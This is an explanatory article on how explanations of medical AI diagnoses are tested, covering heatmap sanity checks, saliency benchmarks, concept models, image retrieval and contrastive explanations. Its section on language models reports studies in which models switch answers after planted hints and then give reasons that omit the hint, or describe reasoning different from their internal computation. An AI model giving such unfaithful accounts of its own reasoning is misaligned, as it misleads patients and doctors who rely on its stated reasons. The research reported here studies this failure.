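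In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the answers. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. A medical equivalent would be a heatmap that stayed the same after researchers retrained the model on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. Such a heatmap could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

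The results also show how easily heatmaps could mislead people. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced pictures much like some of the heatmaps. A clear outline of a tumour in a heatmap is therefore not evidence that the model used the tumour.

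Researchers have since applied the weight test to medical images. In *Enhancing brain tumor detection through deep learning and explainable AI techniques*, the Grad-CAM maps of a tumour before and after the weights were randomised had a correlation of only 0.042. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* found that a newer method, LeGrad, failed the test. Randomising the network's last block changed the predicted disease for between a third and two thirds of the images, yet the maps stayed almost the same, with correlations above 0.93. Even passing the test is a weak guarantee, as the cattle study notes, because a map can depend on the model without highlighting a lesion.

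### Does it mark the disease?

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists on ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and their outlines served as the correct answer. Three others outlined the same findings, which showed how far experts differ. The researchers turned each heatmap into an outline and measured its overlap with the correct one, which is the area the two outlines share divided by the total area they cover together. They also measured the hit rate, which is the share of X-rays on which the heatmap's hottest point falls inside the correct outline.

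Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but on average its overlap was 26.6% worse than that of the second group of radiologists and its hit rate 29.4% worse. It did badly on small or intricately shaped findings, and its overlap for lung lesions was 76.2% worse than the radiologists'. But for some findings it did better than they did, such as consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces and its overlap was 56.1% better. Heatmaps matched the correct outlines somewhat better when the model was more confident (a rank correlation of 0.285).

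Accurate classification did not ensure a good heat map. The model scored 0.969 at recognising support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the hottest point on the map fell on the device only 35.7% of the time.

Saporta and colleagues could not tell whether the models or the heatmaps were at fault. A heatmap may miss the disease because it misrepresents a model that used the right region, or because it correctly shows that the model used something else. For example, a perfectly faithful heatmap of the classifier that reads hospital codes would score close to zero. The study therefore gives good reason not to use heatmaps to locate disease, but it does not establish that Grad-CAM misdescribes models.

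Later results vary greatly with the task. Durak and colleagues cite a mammography study in which the hottest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the lesion 41% of the time. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports 91% for lung tumours on 912 CT images. Its heatmaps missed or barely marked a few lesions, which were typically faint or under 3 millimetres wide.

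### Removing the highlighted region

A more direct test of faithfulness is to remove the highlighted region and run the model again. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, did this for seven heatmap methods and a model that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. They removed 5% of the image at a time, starting with the areas the heatmap ranked as most important, and recorded the model's confidence at each step. The more faithful the heatmap, the faster the confidence should fall and the lower its average should be across all steps.

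When the model ignored the removed parts, the average was 0.512 for removal in random order and 0.336 for removal guided by Grad-CAM, so the regions Grad-CAM marked did matter to this model. When the parts were painted black instead, the averages were 0.355 and 0.347. Black squares don't resemble anything in a real scan, and they probably disrupted the model wherever they fell.

How an explanation looked was a poor guide to its score. On a malignant scan, every method that explains a specific diagnosis highlighted the lesion, but their average scores across the test set ranged from 0.336 to over 0.41. The model classified only 57% of the test scans correctly, so the ranking may not hold for more accurate models.

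Other recent comparisons differ on which method is best. *TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) compared methods on 200 photographs of foot ulcers. Grad-CAM matched the wound more closely, but attention rollout, which traces how information passes between patches of the image, was slightly more faithful to the model. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) found Grad-CAM better on both measures for images of blood cells and breast ultrasound.

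The name "Grad-CAM" also covers different calculations. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and lack the feature maps for which Selvaraju and colleagues designed the method. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 175 papers that had adapted it and found that they often left out important choices, such as where in the network the values came from. Durak and colleagues cite a review in which only one of the 179 radiology studies that used explanation methods formally measured the quality of the explanations.

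### Shapes instead of pixels

In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) tried to describe some of what a model's prediction is based on. Their method divides an image into connected light and dark shapes, labels each by size and geometry, and uses SHAP to estimate how much each contributed to the prediction. It can then produce a sentence such as "The prediction is mainly supported by a large elongated structure and a small circle."

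They tested it with 43 people in 976 trials, using everyday photographs rather than medical images. Participants saw only the region that a method had ranked highest, which had the same area for every method, and chose the object from four options or answered "not sure". They were right 89.7% of the time with MorphoSHAP, 91.7% with Grad-CAM, and 85.6% and 81.6% with two other methods based on SHAP. Participants then saw the whole photograph, its correct label and all four heatmaps. They chose MorphoSHAP as the clearest in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM in 15.2%, although their answers had been at least as accurate with Grad-CAM.

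This makes preference a doubtful measure of usefulness. People also need to know what a dog or a monkey looks like to guess the object. Most patients don't know what a melanoma looks like, and "a small circle" is not the name of a medical finding.

### Similar cases

Image retrieval avoids medical vocabulary by showing past cases with known diagnoses. The system runs every image in an archive through a neural network and stores a list of the values from a late layer, called an embedding. It does the same with the new image and returns the cases whose embeddings are closest. Suppose each embedding has just two numbers and the patient's spot is at (0.9, 0.2). A past melanoma at (0.8, 0.3) is 0.14 away and a past mole at (0.3, 0.8) is 0.85 away, so the system shows the melanoma first.

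A non-specialist can look at the photographs and read their labels, but has to work out which similarities matter. Two spots might have close embeddings because of their borders, their colour or the lighting. *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* used heatmaps to focus the embedding on relevant parts of the image, which raised retrieval accuracy from 77% to 84% in one comparison. This improves the choice of cases, but viewers still have to compare the images themselves.

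That comparison seems to take expertise. *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists* tested a retrieval system on CT scans of patients with interstitial lung disease (inflammation or scarring of the lung tissue). Two readers found the results relevant to their decision in 32 of 61 uses, while an expert radiologist found them relevant in 27 of 28. A single expert is limited evidence, but the gap is large, and patients know far less than any of the three.

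Lesions that look alike may also have different diagnoses. *Definition of an automated Content-Based Image Retrieval (CBIR) system*, an early paper on pigmented skin lesions, found that this was especially common in borderline cases and argued that clinicians should see the conflicting examples too. For a patient, an image of a harmless mole that closely resembles their own spot would illustrate a concrete alternative diagnosis, which a display of only past melanomas would hide.

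The retrieved cases may have played no part in the prediction, because a system can look them up after the classifier has finished. Prototype models, as Durak and colleagues explain, instead learn typical examples of each diagnosis and base the prediction on how closely parts of the new image resemble them. The patient therefore sees the comparison that produced the diagnosis, provided that the prototypes are sensible.

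### Named concepts

Dermatologists describe a spot by findings such as an irregular border, and concept methods connect a model's output to the same terms. Durak and colleagues describe a prominent method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). To test for "irregular border", a developer collects photographs of spots with irregular borders and a control set with smooth ones. The network processes both sets, and a simple classifier finds the boundary that best separates their internal values. The direction across that boundary, from smooth to irregular, is the concept vector v. TCAV then calculates whether a small step in this direction would raise the melanoma score y for each melanoma photograph:

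$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{\text{number of melanoma images with } \nabla y \cdot v > 0}{\text{number of melanoma images}}$$

If the step raises the score for 80 of 100 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. This means the model is usually sensitive to irregular borders when it assesses melanomas. The TCAV score doesn't show that this patient's spot has an irregular border, or that the border decided the diagnosis.

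A concept bottleneck model first scores named concepts in the image, then combines those scores into a diagnosis, often with a weighted sum. In an example from *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), the model correctly predicts melanoma with a confidence of 0.70. Dark, irregular blotches with asymmetric borders contribute +5.0, the absence of uniform pigmentation with smooth borders +1.03, and a blue-white veil +0.76. A patient would need a definition of the veil but could look for the asymmetric borders themselves. A doctor who disagreed about the borders could correct that concept's score and recalculate the diagnosis.

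This evidence is reliable only if each concept score measures what its label describes. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses how the internal values behind the concepts can carry other information, a problem called leakage. For example, if pen marks were common around melanomas in the training photographs, the model might learn to raise its "irregular border" score slightly whenever it detected a pen mark. The explanation would then tell the patient about an irregular border, even though the pen mark had influenced the diagnosis. Moreau et al. (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, distinguish this from a second kind of leakage, in which one concept's score carries information about another concept. They penalise leakage during training. An older remedy is to reduce each concept to yes or no, which leaves less room for hidden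 information.

Chanda and colleagues ran an early large test of concept-style explanations in 2023. Their system looked for characteristics that dermatologists use, diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two, and named those it found while outlining the relevant regions. It was about as accurate as a conventional classifier (81% against 80%). The 116 clinicians in the study first diagnosed images without AI, with an average accuracy of 66.2%. Their accuracy rose to 72.3% when they saw the AI's diagnosis and to 73.2% when they also saw its explanations, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

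The explanations significantly increased the clinicians' confidence and their trust in the system. Their agreement with the AI when it was wrong rose from 63% to 67.9%, though this could have been due to chance. Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy (examining skin through a magnifying instrument) tended to gain slightly more from the explanations, which is discouraging for patients, who have no such experience.

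### A box and a written report

A region box is a rectangle around the suspected disease, like a mark a radiologist might draw. It is easier to read than a glow with blurred edges, but it doesn't show what is wrong inside it, whereas a written report can name the finding. Wagner and Schlippe compared these formats by surveying 33 participants, 15% of whom were medical students rather than qualified physicians. The participants rated eight kinds of explanation for chest X-rays, and a diagnosis with no explanation, from 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores for five of these options.

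| Explanation | Understandable | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box and report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |
| Report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Box | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| None | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |

The box with a report came first on every measure. The heatmap, the format developers use most, scored lower than giving no explanation on every measure except completeness.

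Participants made errors even with formats they rated well. They saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each format, and across all formats, half of the participants trusted the incorrect ones. Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses, but with the box and report, 32% of the participants' diagnoses were still false and another 20% were partly false. Each format was tested with only two cases, so differences between formats may reflect the choice of X-rays.

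The box and the report don't necessarily show how the model reached its diagnosis, because one program can draw the box, another can write the report, and a third can make the prediction. One of Wagner and Schlippe's illustrations pairs a diagnosis of atelectasis (a partly collapsed or airless area of lung) with a fluent report that never mentions it. The report describes a small pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and calls the lungs "otherwise clear". A radiologist would notice the contradiction, but a patient who didn't know the two terms could easily take the report as support for the diagnosis.

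## Can a language model's stated reasons be trusted as evidence?

The reasons shown under a diagnosis can come from three different processes whose output looks alike on the screen. A language model may be explaining its own diagnosis, writing reasons for a separate classifier's diagnosis, or turning computed attributions, such as SHAP values, into sentences.

A language model's explanation starts from a measurement of the model that made the prediction only if it is based on attributions. The weakest evidence is a language model's explanation of another model's diagnosis without access to that model. If a patient tells a chatbot "The AI says this is melanoma" and asks why, the chatbot will probably list the usual signs of melanoma. It has no access to the classifier, so it would give much the same list even if the classifier had based its result on a pen mark.

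### Putting attributions into words

A program can turn SHAP values into a narrative by giving a language model the values, the patient's record and instructions for writing the text. *NEURON* (2026) describes a clinical system of this kind. The features its narratives mentioned accounted for 94% of the total SHAP attribution, and the narratives scored much higher on clinical interpretability than the SHAP values alone. But a narrative can mention the right features and still describe their effects wrongly.

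In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) trained models on four datasets about credit, employment and education, and chose 100 people with unfavourable predictions from each dataset. Five language models then explained each prediction using the three features with the largest SHAP values. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated the direction of a feature's effect correctly 98.6% of the time, and GPT-4o mini 71.2%.

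Most of the errors were what the researchers call plausible falsehoods, which sound reasonable but contradict the SHAP values. In 86% of the errors about direction, the text presented a favourable feature as a reason for the bad result. For example, having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with commitment. Some narratives told students that poor health had affected their result, although the prompt stated that the predictive model had not used health.

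None of these data were medical, but a language model could make the same error in many medical explanations. Joyce Acorn's high body mass index slightly lowered QCancer's estimate of her cancer risk. Because so many texts link obesity to cancer, a language model could easily write that her weight had raised the estimate, and Joyce would have no reason to doubt that explanation.

Software can catch such reversals. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a language model extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the finished text, and the system compares them with the SHAP table. *How good is my story?* (2024) notes that a narrative that matches the table is faithful to the predictive model only if the table is, and that the table can't confirm anything the language model adds, such as an account of why a symptom matters.

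### Planting a hint

When a language model explains its own answer, there is no table to check the explanation against. Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. The model generates its answer partly from this text, so the reasoning can contribute to the result, but it can also leave out much of how the model reached it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined ordinary calculation with something like a memorised table of sums. When asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

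Researchers can test an explanation by planting an influence and checking whether the explanation mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, record the answer, then ask again with a hint that points to a particular option. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option, since the hint probably caused the switch, and calculate

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{switched answers whose explanation mentions the hint}}{\text{all switched answers}}$$

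Suppose a hint towards a wrong diagnosis changes a model's answer in 60 of 100 cases, and the explanation mentions the hint in 15 of those 60. The acknowledgement rate is 25%. The other 45 explanations give reasons for a diagnosis the model did not choose without the hint, and they omit the hint that changed its answer.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran a test of this kind on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, of which the models answered 86–92% correctly without a hint. When the researchers added a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct, ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of cases, while the other two models' explanations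 almost never did. The researchers searched for mentions with fixed text patterns, so they may have missed some indirect ones.

An instruction that names the correct option is more blatant than anything in a normal consultation, and developers train these models partly to follow instructions. But patients often give hints of their own, for example by writing "I'm fairly sure this is melanoma".

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team wrote prompts whose example questions always had the correct answer in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B for a new question even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% across a set of tasks, and the models' explanations never mentioned the position. When Afolabi and colleagues tried a similar arrangement with medical exam questions, the models chose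 a wrong B only 1–2% of the time. Newer models may have lost this weakness, or the questions may have been too easy to reveal it.

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, acknowledge hints that change their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the tests used six types of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so detail is not a sign of faithfulness.

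Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 academic questions, many of them on science. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. When Young applied three ways of deciding what counts as acknowledgement to the same 10,276 cases, the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

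Which text the user sees matters even more. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 such models. In 55.4% of them, the chain of thought mentioned the hint but the final answer did not, and in another 11.8% neither did. A person who read only the final answer would have found no mention of the hint in about two-thirds of cases. Many chat services hide the chain of thought or show only a summary.

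Some researchers think the hint test is too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to re-examine a finding that then decides the answer. Barez and colleagues accept that the test can overstate unfaithfulness, but they point out that a high rate of mentioning the hint guarantees little, because an explanation may mention it and still contain steps that had no effect on the answer.

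### Removing the findings that an explanation cites

A direct way to test a model's stated reasons is to delete a finding it cited and ask the question again. Afolabi and colleagues had each model support its answer with up to five short quotations from the question, then blanked out one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues also report that wrong answers became right at a higher rate than right answers became wrong. This is weak evidence, because each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers to correct, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

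Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six models on 150 questions of the same kind and found that 23.3% of the concepts the models cited changed the answer when removed. One question describes a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o mini correctly recognised DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and chose low parathyroid hormone as the most likely test result, citing five concepts in support.

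| Cited concept | Answer after removing it |
|---|---|
| Abnormal facial features | Unchanged |
| Heart defect | Changed |
| Mother's substance use | Unchanged |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed |
| Low parathyroid function | Changed |

Three of the five concepts in the explanation mattered, giving it a score of 0.60. Two of those three were the model's own conclusions, and only the heart defect was a finding from the case.

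Bolla and colleagues describe the concepts that failed as rationalisations that the model added afterwards. That conclusion is too strong, because if a newborn has several signs of one syndrome, removing the cleft palate may leave plenty of evidence for the same answer, even if the model used the palate. Occlusion has the same problem, since it can give zero to two symptoms when either would be enough. The study's most surprising result was that cited concepts mattered less when the answer was correct (0.212) than when it was wrong (0.398). This could be because easy cases often have many findings that point to the same answer.

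The test can also err in the other direction, because an answer may change for reasons unrelated to the deleted finding. When the researchers only reworded the question about the newborn, GPT-4o mini gave a different answer to one of the three new versions.

Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, avoid some of these problems by measuring how strongly the model favors a diagnosis as well as recording its final answer. They subtract the log-probability of the strongest rival diagnosis from that of the diagnosis being tested, and track how this margin changes as they add or remove evidence. In one case, removing a family history of myasthenia gravis (a disease that weakens the muscles) reduced the margin for that diagnosis by 9.5, but the model still chose it. A test that only checked for a changed answer would have recorded the family history as unused.

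The researchers also showed the models every combination of eight pieces of evidence per case, because findings often matter jointly. Testing each piece alone captured only 18% of the strength of the main effects. Five medical reviewers examined 130 of the strongest effects and judged 111 clinically valid and 11 invalid. In some of the invalid ones, "no recent travel" increased support for an asthma attack or allergic sinusitis. A model explaining an asthma diagnosis would probably not list the absence of travel as a reason.

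*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tests all the stated reasons together, in a system that matches patients with clinical trials. When the system rules a patient ineligible, one language model edits the patient's record so that none of the stated reasons applies. Another checks that the edits changed nothing else relevant, and the system then assesses the new record. If it still rules the patient ineligible, the stated reasons probably left something out. The equivalent test for a diagnosis would remove every cited finding at once, so that one finding could not make up for the removal of another.

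All of these tests require running the model again. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of ways to grade medical reasoning, similarly recommends testing faithfulness by changing the input, because a grader can't measure faithfulness from the text alone.

### Tracing a statement to its sources

A developer can also measure directly which parts of the supplied text a model used, without relying on its stated reasons. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does this by deleting sentences from that text and recording how the probability of the model's original statement changes.

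Suppose a language model reads a three-sentence referral letter and writes "This patient needs an urgent skin appointment". The table shows invented probabilities that the model would write that statement again.

| Text supplied | Probability of the statement | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Whole letter | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| Without "The spot has changed recently" | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| Without "The border is irregular" | 80% | 4 to 1 |
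| Without "The patient has no allergies" | 90% | 9 to 1 |

ContextCite works with log-odds, because probabilities can't go above 100% or below zero. Removing the sentence about change lowers the log-odds by 2.2, and removing the one about the border lowers them by 0.8, so these are the sentences' scores. The sentence about allergies scores zero. If the effects are additive, removing both relevant sentences would reduce the probability to about 31%.

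A real medical record may have hundreds of sentences, and testing each separately would be slow. ContextCite instead deletes random sets of sentences and fits a weighted sum to the results, much as LIME does:

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here f(v) is the probability of the original statement, v has a 1 for each sentence kept and a 0 for each one deleted, b is a constant, and the weights w are the scores. The fitting method sets most weights to zero because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to score 98 sentences, two of which were mainly responsible for the answer.

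Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the method on encyclopaedia articles and news rather than medical records. The method also needs the probabilities that a model assigns to its own words, which some commercial services do not provide. It scores only sentences in the supplied text, so if a model's statement comes from what it learned in training, as most general medical knowledge does, no sentence should receive a high score.

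A citation that the model writes itself points to a passage that should support the statement, whether or not that passage caused it. Suppose a letter reads "Her mother did not have melanoma" and the model writes that the patient has a family history of the disease. A search for supporting passages would find none. ContextCite, which looks for the passages that caused a statement, should identify the sentence about the mother, which would reveal the misreading. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a statement is less likely to be accurate when the passages that caused it do not support it.

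A supporting citation may still be more useful to patients, because they can compare the cited passage with the claim without access to the model. A citation to the patient's own letter is easiest to check, while one to a technical paper may be little help.

### Reading a diagnosis inside the model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the numbers computed inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it handled medical cases. They looked for internal features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as pregnancy. (Elsewhere, "feature" means a piece of the input.) To find these features, they trained a more readable substitute for part of the model. They then traced how the features influenced one another and the next word.

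In the main case, a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. When prompted for one other symptom to ask about, the model answered "visual disturbances".

The researchers found the following steps before the answer:

1. Internal features for the pregnancy, the pain, the headache, the blood pressure and the liver results became active.
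2. Together, these activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the prompt did not name. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure.
3. Features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts also became active, as an alternative.
4. The pre-eclampsia features activated features for its other signs, including visual disturbances and protein in the urine, the model's two most likely answers.

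To test whether pre-eclampsia led to the answer, the researchers suppressed its features in the original model. This reduced the activity of the features for its other signs, and the most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. The experiment gave causal evidence for both the main diagnosis and the alternative. The model's written rationale also named pre-eclampsia, so it was right about the main step, but the part the researchers quote does not mention the gallbladder.

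A case of possible heart failure was less clear. The patient had swollen ankles and increasing breathlessness, and the model suggested asking about chest pain, saying the answer would significantly change the diagnostic approach. Internal features for heart failure and for acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) both made the model more likely to suggest this question. But the listed symptoms only weakly activated the acute coronary syndrome features, and the researchers could not tell whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under the two diagnoses.

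These are selected successes on textbook cases. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then reveals only a small part of the computation. It also requires access to the model's internals and experts to interpret the patterns. For now, a patient can't get such a trace from a chatbot, but these traces show that a diagnosis can shape a model's answer before the model mentions it.

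### When an unfaithful reason is still useful

Barez and colleagues found that 14 of 35 recent medical AI papers using chain of thought treated it as an account of how the model worked. This is hard to justify without further tests, but an explanation can also serve as an argument for the diagnosis. Suppose a model names the right disease because the case resembles one in its training data, then gives textbook reasons. Those reasons don't describe how the model reached the diagnosis, but a doctor can still compare them with the patient's findings and with medical knowledge. If they are consistent with both, they support the diagnosis.

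Barez and colleagues warn that such explanations may still encourage too much trust and hide systematic errors. The risk is greater for patients, who can check only some of the claims. If a chatbot writes that a spot is probably melanoma because it has grown since March and has an irregular border, the patient can confirm the growth and look up whether it is a warning sign, but the border is harder to judge. The patient also can't easily tell whether the explanation left out a finding that favours a harmless mole.

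A small study suggests that non-specialists have trouble judging these answers. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the three chatbots' replies to 30 questions from an online medical forum. The physicians rated ChatGPT's replies highest for accuracy and completeness and lowest for potential harm, while the laypeople rated all three chatbots about equally well. The ChatGPT replies that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. Presentation may influence physicians as well, and *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* examines how different explanation formats affect their decisions.

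Patients can run a version of the hint test themselves, without medical knowledge. Someone who suggested melanoma in the first message can start a new conversation, describe the same spot without naming a disease, and see whether the diagnosis changes. One repeat is not enough, because answers also vary by chance. When Bolla and colleagues asked each exam question ten times, the six models' average consistency ranged from 73% to 96%. If the model usually diagnoses melanoma with the suggestion and a mole without it, the suggestion probably influenced the answer, even if the explanation mentioned only the border and the colour.

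## How are rival diagnoses obtained and compared?

A patient can get an alternative diagnosis by accident if a chatbot diagnoses melanoma in one conversation and a harmless mole in the next. Methods designed to produce alternatives either list the other diagnoses that a model rates as possible or explain why it ranked one above another. Patients may need both, because a list doesn't show which finding distinguishes melanoma from a mole, and a comparison of those two is little help if the spot is something else.

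### Where the list comes from

A classifier computes a probability for every diagnosis it can name, so software only has to rank them to list the alternatives. The list can contain only diagnoses that the developers used as labels in training. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey by Tim Miller, illustrates this limit with an imaginary program that classifies pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. A user asks why it didn't label an eight-legged animal an octopus, and the answer is that it only classifies arthropods. *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians* (Tekkesinoglu and Pudas, 2024) describes a medical model with the same limit. It has three labels: normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease. If a patient's memory problems result from vascular dementia or a vitamin deficiency, the right diagnosis isn't on the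 list, but the three probabilities still add up to 100%.

The order of the list also depends on how common each diagnosis was in the training data. Tekkesinoglu and Pudas had 1,095 samples from people with mild cognitive impairment and 363 from people with Alzheimer's. If a patient's results were equally typical of both, a model that had learned these frequencies would still give mild cognitive impairment about three times the probability. This is reasonable in a clinic with the same mix of patients, but the samples came from a research study, and a memory clinic may see a much larger share of patients with Alzheimer's. A diagnosis may therefore rank second mainly because of how the study recruited participants.

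A language model has no fixed set of labels, so it can name any disease that appeared in its training text. A user can ask it for ten possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, but it writes the ranking as text, so the diagnoses don't come with probabilities.

Another option is to ask for a single diagnosis many times and count the answers. If 20 runs produce melanoma 13 times, a mole 5 times and a keratosis twice, the counts form a ranked list. This method misses any disease that the model would always rank second, although asking for a ranked list would reveal it.

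The counts can also depend on details unrelated to the patient, such as the order of the options. *CaseScope* (2026) tested models on pathology cases with ten possible diagnoses, rotating the options through ten orders. Commercial models chose the correct diagnosis in 57.3–78.3% of cases on a single attempt, but they were right in all ten orders in only 31.9–61.7%. Repeating the question in one fixed order would hide this instability. Without any options, the models named the exact disease in 30.3–60.6% of cases, so much of their success depended on being given the list.

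### Why this diagnosis rather than that one?

In *Contrastive Explanation*, Miller (2018) argues that people who ask "Why P?" usually mean "Why P rather than Q?", based on his survey of more than 250 papers in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. P is the fact, and Q is the foil, which is often what the person expected. For example, someone who thought a spot was a mole and is told it is melanoma wants to know what makes it different from a mole.

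The philosopher Peter Lipton's difference condition requires an answer to "Why P rather than Q?" to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. In Miller's example, a program labels a picture as a crow, and someone asks why it isn't a magpie. The beak, feathers and wings help to explain the label, but they don't answer the question because magpies have them too. The answer should mention the magpie's white colouring. Miller therefore objects to systems that answer a contrastive question with two complete explanations, one for each outcome, because they are longer than necessary and the user still has to find the difference.

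People often don't state the foil, the alternative they have in mind, so it is hard to know which explanation they need. Miller's survey uses the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?". "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was to leave the door closed, but not if it was to turn on the air conditioning. A patient who asks "Why melanoma?" may be comparing the diagnosis with a mole, with what the family doctor said, or with another spot on the same arm that the system called harmless last year. A system can let the patient choose the foil or assume that it is the second-ranked diagnosis. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, already let users choose by accepting questions of the form "Why didn't you do X?".

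Some philosophers, including Van Bouwel and Weber, whom the survey cites, think that not every request for an explanation has a foil, because people also ask plain questions out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world. The study by Liedeker and colleagues gives another reason for caution. Its physicians gave exclusion sentences low scores even for completeness, although such sentences covered more diagnoses. In interviews, they also objected to getting the same types of explanation for every case, however ambiguous it was. A contrast may be most useful when two diagnoses are close.

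### Subtracting one score from another

Feature attribution can answer a contrastive question if it explains the difference between two scores instead of a single score. For diagnoses a and b, the quantity to explain is the margin:

$$M_{a,b}(x) = z_a(x) - z_b(x)$$

Here z is a diagnosis's score before the classifier converts the scores into probabilities. The table expands the example of the invented classifier introduced at the start, showing the contributions for all three diagnoses.

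| Finding | Melanoma | Mole | Keratosis | Melanoma minus mole | Melanoma minus keratosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 millimetres wide | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Recent change | 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Total score | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Width supplies 40% of the melanoma score, but it adds the same amount to the mole score, so it doesn't help distinguish the two. The entire margin between them comes from the recent change. Width does help distinguish melanoma from a keratosis. An ordinary attribution would show the patient the same melanoma column whether they asked why the diagnosis wasn't a mole or why it wasn't a keratosis.

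The same subtraction works inside a neural network. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) points out that a network's last layer has one set of weights for each class. Only the difference between two classes' sets affects which of them scores higher, so an explanation can leave out everything else in that layer.

In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) applied the idea to visual concepts extracted automatically from a network that classifies everyday photographs. One concept was important for recognising beagles in general but did little to separate them from English foxhounds, probably because both are hounds. Another concept from the beagle set favoured the foxhound. More of the concepts separated beagles from Rhodesian ridgebacks, which the network confused with beagles less often.

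To check the rankings, the researchers removed the two highest-ranked concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes. Removing these concepts generally moved the margin in the predicted direction more than removing random ones did. The researchers advise relying more on the order and sign of the scores than on their exact size, because the concepts capture only part of what the network computes.

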